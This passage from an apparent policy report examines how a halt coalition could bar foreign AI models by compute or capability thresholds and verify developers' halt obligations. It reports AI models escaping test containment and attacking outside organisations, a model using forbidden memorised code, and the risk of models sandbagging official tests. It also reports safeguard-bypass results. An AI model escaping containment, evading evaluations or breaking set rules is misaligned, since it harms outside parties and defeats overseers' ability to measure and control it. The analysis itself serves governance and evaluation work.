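Raising the line makes sense for a regulator who wants to supervise the few developers at the frontier, but it would usually be a mistake for a halt. If a level of capability is dangerous, it remains dangerous when 300 models have reached it. Methods also improve, so a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2024. A safety-minded drafter should therefore expect to lower the line over time, even though it would then cover more products.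 The statute will need a procedure for changing the number.

An import line also becomes outdated faster than the domestic line it copies. The treaty's ban on research into cheaper training should slow efficiency gains inside the coalition, but researchers in non-member states would continue their work. If both lines started at 10²⁴, after a few years a foreign model just under the import line could be far better than anything a member firm could lawfully train with the same compute. The coalition might have difficulty noticing this, because it would have told its own experts to stop working on the subject.

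In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This is the headline finding of Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong, the company confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and added that many of the models used considerably less.

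backslashN considered this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training runs, replied in the same discussion that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He pointed out that the statement covers most of the year's Claude models and leaves room for the largest, Fable and Mythos, to have used more. On his guess, Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, so a developer would still need about 10²⁶ to match it. That is a hundred times MIRI's upper line. At a sixfold yearly gain, the same ability would fall below 10²⁴ in about two and a half years.

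The disclosure makes it very hard for a coalition of middle powers without the United States to choose a threshold. An import line at 10²⁶ would admit most of the year's Claude models, including some of the best in the world, so the ban would do little to improve safety or exert pressure. A line at 10²⁴ would exclude practically every leading model, which would cause most of the harm of a ban on all outside AI, though it would at least allow ordinary software. A coalition led by the United States and China would lose much less by adopting the lower line.

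Some developers are looking for a measure that does not age in this way. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the main stage of training. Better methods lower the loss even when compute stays the same, so a limit on loss would account for them. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. A loss limit would also be awkward to apply to imports, because developers usually sell the model after that later training, and an official would need the earlier version to measure the loss properly.

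### What a border authority can find out

An official with an open-weight file can count its parameters, and the published code for running the model shows how many are active for each token. The file does not record how many tokens the developer trained on or any later training. Some developers publish a token count in a technical report, but they choose what to include and often leave out later training.

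The parameter count alone is still useful, because rearranging the formula gives D = C/(6N), the number of tokens at which a model of known size crosses a given line. A model with 37 billion active parameters reaches 10²⁴ FLOP at 4.5 trillion tokens, 10²⁵ at 45 trillion and 10²⁶ at 450 trillion. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens to train such a model in 2024. An official who knew only the size of a newer model of this kind could be fairly confident that it had crossed 10²⁴, but would have to guess whether it had crossed 10²⁵.

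Very small models are also easy to judge. A network with 10 million parameters, a plausible size for software that does a single job, would need more than 16,000 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁴. An official could clear it without asking the developer anything. The hard cases are medium-sized models with long, unreported later training, such as gpt-oss-120B.

Officials have much less information about hosted services, because the provider doesn't disclose even the parameter count. Outsiders then estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the share of the chips' capacity that the developer used. They infer several of these numbers from prices, power supplies and press reports.

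The Anthropic disclosure shows how far off such estimates can be. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the company's training compute were typically too high. Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ and now thinks several of them took less than 10²⁶. The earlier estimate was careful, and it was of an American company that publishes a good deal about itself. A member state using it to enforce a 10²⁶ line would have barred models that were under the line.

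Part of Nesov's revision concerns number format. AI chips usually process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's new Rubin chips process them 4.4 times as fast. The same chips running for the same number of weeks can therefore produce quite different FLOP totals, depending on the format. A statute has to specify whether operations in every format count equally, or developers and officials will reach different totals from the same records.

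Moonshot's Kimi K3 would pose most of these problems at once. Anyone can count its parameters, but the model file does not record the history at issue in Washington's allegations about chips in Thailand and distillation. An official could use 6ND to estimate the model's training compute, but would be relying on Moonshot for the token count and would not know how much compute any distillation had saved.

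California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law) requires the state's review of its frontier AI definitions to consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. California has jurisdiction over most of the companies concerned and can demand their records, but a country outside the United States would have to make disclosure a condition of access to its market.

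### Gaps in the line, and remedies

Even with perfect records, counting only the compute used in the main training run can miss much of what makes a model capable. The literature on training-compute lines describes several ways to get around such lines and suggests a correction for each.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. A developer could train a model to just below the line and then fine-tune it in stages, each too small to attract attention. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning produced a statistically significant performance gain of about 2% once it used 14.4% as much compute as the original training. They recommended that the American government count fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.

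The EU's simpler solution is to apply its line to cumulative compute, so that all the stages count toward the total. An import ban should do the same, and its definition should state whether the total includes failed runs and the compute used to generate artificial training data. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how a laboratory can have one model work at length on mathematics or programming problems, keep the best solutions and train the next model on them. Much of the compute then goes into producing the data, and a count of the final run would leave it out.

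Cumulative counting also helps with derivative models. If a company downloads DeepSeek-V3 and retrains it for a week, the total should include the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that somebody else used to train the original. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 included a version of this rule. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a fine-tuned copy of a covered model would have become a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. With less extra compute, it would have remained a derivative of the original. That compute threshold was 30% of the bill's main line of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the equivalent for a 10²⁴ line would be 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

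In an import ban, the dividing point would determine only who is responsible for a derivative model, because the derivative would inherit its parent's training compute in either case. Whether the ban covered Singapore's Qwen-based national model would depend on how much compute was used to train the underlying Qwen model, and a derivative of a small Qwen model could remain available.

Distillation is harder to deal with, because the new model contains none of the larger model's parameters and takes far less compute to train. Adding all of the larger model's compute to the new model's total would be excessive, because a spam filter trained on a few thousand answers from Fable 5 would then count as a frontier model.

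Pistillo and Villalobos recommend allowing for a saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses a model. A distilled model that took 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train would then count as up to 2 × 10²⁴, which is above MIRI's line. They make a similar allowance for model expansion, in which a developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training. This saves between 20% and 76% of the compute, so a run recorded as 9 × 10²³ FLOP might be equivalent to as much as 3.8 × 10²⁴. They acknowledge that these figures come from experiments not designed for this purpose. The figures are good enough for a regulator deciding whom to question, but if a company's access to a market depended on the exact multiplier, its lawyers would contest it, probably successfully.

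The multiplier also works only if the authority knows that distillation took place. The company whose model was copied may have the best evidence, in its records of who sent millions of queries and from which accounts. But it is also a competitor with an interest in the outcome, so the authority should examine the records and not just accept the accusation.

Inference poses a different problem, since a model can perform better without further training if it spends more computation on each answer, either by reasoning for longer or by producing many attempts and choosing the best. Ord suggests as a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷. The gain is largest for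 tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Many techniques stop helping beyond a certain point, though Ord notes that laboratories were raising that point quickly.

According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), no compute line in force counts inference. Ord objects to adding inference to the total because the result would depend on how somebody uses the model, so the same file could be legal for one customer and illegal for another. He suggests a second, lower line for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. For example, a rule could cover every model above 10²⁶ and any reasoning model above 10²⁴. With the EU's 10²⁵ as the main line and 10²⁴ as the lower one, the ban would exclude DeepSeek-V3 and include R1, which seems right. A coalition that started from MIRI's 10²⁴ would have to put its lower line around 10²³, where the ban would begin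 to cover ordinary chatbots.

A halt agreement already deals with part of this gap, because the coalition controls the chips on which its own residents run models. Someone in a member state who downloads an open-weight model and has 16 H100s can't give it 10,000 times the usual inference on many tasks at once, and a larger installation would be monitored. Hosted services are a greater worry because the provider runs the model in data centres abroad, where the coalition sees nothing, and can increase inference without changing the model. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. A compute line that is tolerable for downloaded models may therefore be too high for hosted services, and the drafter could reasonably set a separate line for each.

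All of these corrections depend on the developer's records. A foreign developer who says nothing should not end up better off than one who reports honestly, so the statute needs to presume that a model is above the line unless its developer declares its parameters, tokens, later training and any other models used, with enough evidence to check the declaration. MIRI's draft uses this kind of presumption for chip sales to non-members.

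If the presumption applied to every model, it would bring back the worst feature of the ban on all outside AI. Thousands of small developers would never hear of the requirement, and many open-weight models have no owner who would file a declaration. Because parameter counts are visible, the statute could exempt small models from declaring. A model with a billion active parameters would need about 170 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is implausible, so the exemption could cover anything smaller. If the tenfold multiplier for distillation applies, the model would need only 17 trillion tokens, which is quite possible, and the exemption would have to stop at around 100 million parameters. That would still exempt most single-purpose software.

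The presumption is reliable only if the authority can check what developers declare. A declaration is easy to falsify when nobody can visit the data centre, and a developer who has built a model to fall just below the line has a strong incentive to leave some compute out. But the member state has the model, or at least access to it, and can test it. If a model declared at 5 × 10²³ FLOP performs as well as the best models in the world, the authority has good grounds to reject the declaration. Capability tests are therefore a useful second check even where the law sets the line in FLOP.

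## Barring only models above a capability line

A capability line bars a foreign model for what it can do, regardless of its training compute or its developer's country. It suits the safety purpose of a ban better than country or compute does, and it exempts nearly all ordinary software, such as spam filters, which lack dangerous abilities. The authority also needs less from the developer, because it tests the finished model rather than reconstructing its training. But it has to run a licensing procedure. Officials must choose the dangerous abilities, find tests for them, set a score above which a model is barred, test each model before admitting it, and test it again after updates. They could not do this for every product, so they would have to use a compute or size threshold to choose which models to test.

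### Choosing the abilities and the score

American proposals for testing mostly name the dangers of cyber attack, biological weapons and escape from human control. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* treats these as common ground among current plans. A halt also needs to cover autonomous AI research, and arguably to put it first, because that ability would let members get around their own limits.

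Cyber attack is the easiest of the four to test, since a computer can check whether an attack worked. In biology, testers can ask a model about laboratory methods or see whether it helps novices through a harmless stand-in procedure, but nobody can run the final experiment. For AI research, testers can give a model problems to work on and compare its results with those of human experts, which takes a lot of computing and some judgement to mark.

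Testing whether a model can escape is itself dangerous. *Regulate, Don’t Ban* describes how an OpenAI model being tested hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. It adds that Anthropic then reported that its own models had reached the open internet and attacked three organisations. Both companies found out only days or weeks later. An import authority's laboratory would need better containment than either company had.

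The barring score also needs a fixed reference. Government testers usually compare a new model with the best current models, so "well below the frontier" describes a stronger model each year. A halt statute should therefore name specific reference models and freeze the list. A coalition led by the United States and China could use the best model its members lawfully run on the day the halt begins, because an import no stronger than that adds little danger. Middle powers' own models are much weaker, and using them as the reference would bar nearly every leading product. These countries could instead use the best foreign models already on their markets, which would keep current products available and bar stronger successors.

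### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

The closest thing to a trial run of this approach took place in July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the model that set off the argument in Washington about a ban. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covered only the model's ability to carry out cyber attacks.

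One part used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards working attack code. The scale runs from reaching the faulty code and making it crash up to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of June. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20.

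The other part was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model got ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had a deliberate way in, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses once it had initial access.

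Kimi K3's safeguards, the measures meant to stop people misusing it, didn't prevent it from attempting any of this.

CAISI places models on a common scale with a method inspired by item response theory, which school examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. On its scale a 400-point rise multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

new odds = old odds × 10^(points gained / 400)

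If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it about 91% of the time, which is odds of 10 to 1. A statute could set its line on this scale and require a model's whole margin of error to lie below it. Kimi K3's margin was wider than other models' because the way Moonshot hosted it limited what testers could run, so its score came from ExploitBench alone. Counting uncertain results against developers would give them a good reason to offer testers better access.

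The evaluation had no pass mark, so a licensing official could have used it to justify either allowing or barring Kimi K3. A rule against models that can take over a browser would have allowed it, but a rule against models that can complete a simulated corporate attack unaided would have barred it.

### How quickly a decision goes out of date

The British and American testers published on 23 July, seven days after the launch and four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. That is fast enough for a test before admission, but they were this fast because they tested only one field, with two instruments. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (known as Z.ai outside China) released on 16 June, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covered general ability and security.

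Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It uses the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from later training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Zhipu let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. On Zhipu's figures, its score for building exploits rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to KrASIA. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported.

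| Model | Announced | US government assessment | Days between | Score for building exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 8 July | 22 | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 23 July (with the UK) | 7 | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 17 September | 34 | 54% (developer's figure) |

A coalition that barred models scoring above 40% would have admitted GLM-5.2 on 8 July. Five weeks later, a model built on the same base scored well above that line. Anyone with GLM-5.2's weights, enough chips and Zhipu's skill could in principle have built a similar model, so testing an open-weight model gives only a lower bound on the capability it can reach with further training. The line should therefore be some way below the level that worries the drafter.

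Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos Preview so good at building exploits that in April it gave access only to selected defenders of important software. By the end of the summer, a similar ability was available in GLM-5.3, a free download. On 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026).

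Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, so a coalition shouldn't rely on their claims alone. But CAISI had also tested GLM-5.3 and considered it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had seen from an open-weight model.

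The practical danger is less clear. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu released the weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. A month is a short time, and victims often can't identify an attacker's tools, but the lack of attributed attacks is still some reason not to treat a test score as a forecast of damage.

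The lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how long a decision to bar a model lasts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 four to seven months behind the closed frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned that this didn't show whether open developers would reproduce the large jump that Mythos Preview had made. Within weeks, Zhipu reproduced that jump in building exploits. A coalition that bars a hosted American model should therefore expect much of the same ability in an open-weight model about half a year later, and will have to test that model too.

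Retesting works differently for open-weight models and hosted services. An open-weight file doesn't change, and officials can identify an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but anyone can publish altered versions, and officials can't test them all. A hosted service has one provider, who can replace the model overnight under the same name. The statute should require the provider to report changes, and the authority should run unannounced tests through ordinary customer accounts to catch unreported ones.

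### Errors near the line

An imperfect test is good enough for models far above or below the line. Near the line, whether a model is barred can depend on chance, on which test the authority picked and on how hard the testers tried.

With so few attempts, chance can affect which models are barred. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts at The Last Ones is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. Suppose the statute bars any model that completes the attack at least once in ten attempts, and a model's true success rate is 10%. The chance that it fails every time, and so is allowed in, is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the developer can submit the same model three times, the chance that it is allowed in at least once rises to 72%. The authority should therefore pool attempts across submissions of the same model.

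GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, the margin of error on that 1.5-point difference would be about 4.6 points either way. Under a rule that barred models at least as good as Mythos Preview, chance would largely have determined whether GLM-5.3 was barred.

More attempts would reduce that error, but they wouldn't show which test is the right one. eWeek reported figures from Zhipu in which GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 were almost level at finding known flaws (84.5% and 83.8%), but Mythos 5 was well ahead at building exploits (78.0% to 54.4%). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a third result, from an index that combines several cyber tests, which places GLM-5.3 where closed models were six to seven months earlier. That would be early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed, even though GLM-5.3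 and Mythos Preview built exploits at almost the same rate.

General ability poses the same problem. Suppose two foreign models tie on an index that merges many benchmarks into one score. The authority then gives both models whole research tasks and marks the results by hand. One averages 80% and the other 65%. An import line at 75% on the research tasks would bar the first model and admit the second, while a line on the index would bar both or admit both.

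Both measurements could be right, because an average over many short tests and a mark for a finished piece of research measure different things. For a halt, the research tasks are probably closer to the ability that matters. But they take longer to run and depend on the marker's judgement, which a barred company would contest.

Testers can also fail to elicit a model's best performance. Elicitation takes good instructions, suitable tools, enough computation and sometimes extra training. AISI made no special effort to do this with open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Someone who wants to misuse a model can spend months on elicitation. Test results also depend on the software around the model. In a ranking of difficult programming projects that KrASIA cites, GLM-5.3 came second while running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A statute should specify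 the tools and the token limit for each test, and the authority will have to update both as better tools appear.

Memorised answers inflate scores. In a test described in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs examined, code that GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. The model could compare the altered code with the original it remembered, which is easier than finding a flaw without the original. In a separate test, it reproduced memorised code even though Irregular had forbidden this. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent the problem, because the memorised code is stored in the model's parameters.

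Testing on private code that no developer has seen would address this problem, but a secret test is hard to defend when a government uses it to shut a company out of a market. If the authority publishes the test, the next models may learn it. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the results and some sample tasks, and let an independent reviewer inspect the rest.

An import ban would also give developers a reason to want low scores. Almost none of the existing evidence reflects that incentive. Zhipu advertised GLM-5.3's results because a high score attracts customers. If a high score kept a model out of a market, its developer could train it to do badly on anything that looked like an official test. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted.

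A model might also recognise a test and hold back without having been trained to. A simulated network with no defenders and a neat chain of flaws contains plenty of clues that it is a test. With an open-weight model, testers can briefly train a copy on similar tasks, which often brings out an ability the model would otherwise withhold. They can't do that with a hosted service unless the provider lets them. An estimate of training compute can help testers spot withheld ability, because a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train but scores like a much smaller one deserves a closer look.

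### Two proposals that put testing first

Two contributors to Just Security responded to Kimi K3 by proposing to test models before excluding them, with different rules for models not yet tested.

The *Regulate, Don't Ban* plan would admit any model that passes an assessment of its risks of cyber attack, biological weapons and escape from control, whatever its origin and whether its weights are open or closed. A model that failed would stay out, and the government could withdraw one that passed if later tests found a flaw. The contributor doesn't insist on a particular tester, which could be an industry body like the one that supervises American stockbrokers, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested, or a network of private auditors run by CAISI, as a bill called the Great American AI Act would provide. In the long run the contributor would prefer a neutral international agency whose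 results all governments accept. Such an agency would fit easily into a halt coalition, and joint testing would make it harder for a member that depends on trade with a non-member to mark that country's models leniently.

Under the *Test, Standardize, Restrict* plan, an untested model would stay on sale while the government gathers evidence. CAISI would test Chinese models and publish the results, preferably with allies. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would use the findings to write voluntary standards. Cloud companies and large customers would adopt these first, and procurement contracts would later make them binding, as happened with the institute's guidance on protecting sensitive government information. The Commerce Department would restrict particular models, developers or uses only after these steps. The Just Security article argues that restrictions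 based on published tests would be more likely to survive in court.

That order makes sense for a government worried about espionage or unreliable products, but it is too slow for a halt because the model can spread while officials are still writing the standard. In the contributor's own experience, the delay came after testing. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. A halt statute should keep a model out until someone has tested it, and set a deadline for the authority so that a shortage of testers doesn't block every model.

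According to *Regulate, Don't Ban*, China already requires foreign and domestic developers to submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it meets strict content rules before they offer it to the Chinese public. Beijing would therefore find it awkward to object in principle to another country's testing, and the rule shows that a country with a large market can make developers submit their models. But it is a weak precedent for a capability line because it covers content, and it hasn't stopped Chinese laboratories from releasing models that are very good at hacking.

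The cost of testing is modest. Just Security's contributor estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust CAISI, including regular evaluations of Chinese models. Most of the money would presumably go on specialists and on writing new tests, because the computation is cheap. AISI put a single run of The Last Ones at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at advertised prices, so ten runs cost less than $1,000 with either model. A halt coalition would have to spend more, because it would test models from every non-member and cover biology and AI research as well, but the cost would still be small for governments with a fifth of world output between them.

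### Too capable or poorly safeguarded

A model can be dangerous because it is highly capable or because its developer has done little to stop people misusing it. A halt is concerned with the first danger, while most current American proposals deal at least partly with the second.

A capability line drawn between Kimi K3 and its much more capable American rivals would bar the American models and admit Kimi K3. A rule about safeguards would probably do the opposite, because Kimi K3 helped with attacks on request, while the American models are sold with their safeguards on. UK AISI / CAISI switched those safeguards off only to measure the most the models could do. For a middle-power coalition that neither superpower had joined, the choice between these rules would decide which country's AI its citizens could buy.

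The standards in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* would measure how easily users can get round a model's refusals, whether instructions hidden in a document can hijack it, whether it contains a back door and whether it repeats a hostile government's politics. These tests are useful before buying a product, but a model better than any human at AI research could pass all of them. A halt needs to keep that model out. The customers who wanted it for AI research would be respectable companies with no need to get round its refusals.

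Anthropic's case against GLM-5.3 also rests mainly on safeguards. Fasano and colleagues bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. That difference matters a great deal to a hospital worried about ransomware. An import rule based on safeguards would also suit Anthropic, whose own models are at least as capable as GLM-5.3.

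The *Regulate, Don't Ban* plan comes closer, since its three tests concern dangerous abilities. But it doesn't specify whether a model must lack the ability or only refuse to use it for the wrong person. A halt statute has to require testing with safeguards off. For open-weight models, this reflects real conditions, because anyone with the weights can usually train the refusals away. AISI didn't need to remove the refusals from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which sometimes refused a task and then did it when asked again. The provider of a hosted service has to supply a version without safeguards, and if it won't, the authority should presume the model is above the capability line.

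A strict line for cyber attack would remove some of the best tools for cyber defence. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's model, it first asked an American closed model to analyse the attack, but the model refused because the request looked like hacking. Hugging Face then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, running on its own computers. Defenders' need for such models is another reason for a halt to put AI research first and set the cyber line fairly high.

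### Models that nobody can recall

If a hosted model later fails a test, the provider or the network can cut it off, but copies of published weights stay in use. The *Regulate, Don't Ban* plan relies on withdrawing models that fail, so it can't stop the use of an open-weight model that passes at first and fails later.

Admitting an open-weight model is therefore permanent in a way that admitting a hosted service isn't, so the statute should set a lower capability line for open-weight models. Under a compute threshold, hosted services needed the lower line instead, because their providers can add as much inference as they like. A capability test can account for that directly by giving the hosted model a generous amount of computation.

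Refusing to admit a model would reduce its use even though its weights would still be available, because cloud companies and large employers would mostly obey. A halt coalition could also control the chips needed to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each. The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities hold 1.28 terabytes, so a private owner would have to compress the model further or run it very slowly from ordinary memory. GLM-5.3, which is better than Kimi K3 at building exploits, needs about 350 gigabytes at the same compression and would fit on five H100s.

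## Exempting developers under verified halt obligations

A capability test measures a finished model, so the authority can't use it to find out what the developer is training next, which is what a halt is meant to stop. A ban could therefore depend on the developer's conduct. It would cover AI from non-member states unless the developer had accepted verified halt obligations, meaning the same limits and inspections that member firms face. A developer that qualified could sell in every member state even if its own government had refused to join.

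If the exemption followed MIRI's draft treaty, a company seeking it would keep every training run below 10²⁴ FLOP and accept the treaty's limits on unmonitored chips and on research. It would sign these terms with the coalition's inspectors and receive a revocable certificate.

The exemption does more for fair competition than for safety. A company could sign the halt obligations today and still offer a model it trained last year with a hundred times the permitted compute, so the statute has to specify whether the certificate covers older models.

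### What inspectors would have to check

Verification starts with chips, because a company can't do much training without them. Inspectors can compare invoices and serial numbers with the machines in a developer's data centres. Rented chips are easier to miss. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, and renting them would cost about $2 million at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud companies already record the hardware and chip-hours each customer uses, for billing. But each company records only its own customers' use, so a developer could leave one supplier off its declaration.

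Inspectors also need to know what the chips are being used for. Software that reads power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, in tests where nobody tried to fool it. If such software mislabelled 5% of training runs and 5% of other jobs, and 10 of a developer's 1,000 computing jobs were undeclared training runs, it would flag nine or ten of those runs and about 50 innocent jobs. Counters built into the chips would be better, but Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Ansari finds that the hardware checks a treaty most needs are generally the least mature.

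Scher and colleagues begin verification with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. They would check the limits on research through interviews, whistleblowers and other methods. Research is the hardest part to verify because a team can develop a better training method in small experiments that need no approval.

The obligations also have to cover affiliates, because if they bound only the company that signs, its parent could train the next model. The ownership and control definitions in the American bills would be useful for deciding which companies must sign together.

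| What inspectors check | What the company can open by itself | What it can't provide by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it owns | Invoices, serial numbers, its own data centres | Visas for inspectors, searches for undeclared sites |
| Chips it rents | Permission for cloud companies to release its records | Records that local law forbids those companies to release |
| Training runs | Logs, code, saved versions of models | Data that secrecy law keeps in the country |
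| Research | Project plans, interviews with staff | Legal protection for employees who report a breach |
| Affiliates | Share registers, contracts, staff transfers | Anything held by a state laboratory |

China's 2021 Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese developer that opened its records to a coalition inspectorate could break that law, depending on how the Chinese government classified the inspectors.

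Governments sometimes change policy when their companies would otherwise lose access to a market. For years China stopped American regulators from inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would remove those companies from American exchanges if the obstruction continued. China signed an inspection agreement in August 2022, and by December the American audit regulator announced it had complete access. No company could have arranged this by itself. But audit files are much less sensitive than a leading AI laboratory's training records, so the precedent is only partly encouraging.

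A developer whose government won't cooperate could move its large clusters to a member state, where inspectors have legal powers. That would settle most questions about its declared chips and training runs. The move would not rule out a second cluster at home, and the research staff might remain there.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest equivalent to such inspections in late 2026 is an arrangement at two American developers. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The company can't veto their reports,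 but it can require them to remove certain categories of information, including model architectures.

METR had already spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR's team reviewed data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

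OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations with narrower tasks:

- Apollo Research has a team of six working inside the company for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are investigating whether models try to subvert the measures meant to keep them aligned and under control.
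- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and plans to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

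These assessors check whether models behave badly and whether the company would notice, while a halt inspector would check whether the company has stopped. METR could report that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed without finding any breach, because Anthropic never promised METR to go slower. METR saw figures for training compute, but none of the announced assessments involves searching for undeclared chips or examining affiliates.

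The companies also control the terms of these assessments. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Unreleased models matter most for a halt. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too many social ties to Anthropic's staff. The criticism about authority is correct and would apply to any assessor working by invitation. Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing a month before it admitted METR, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety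 review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

OpenAI's terms for interviews are the least suited to verifying a halt. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An inspector trying to find forbidden research through whistleblowers could not work under such a rule.

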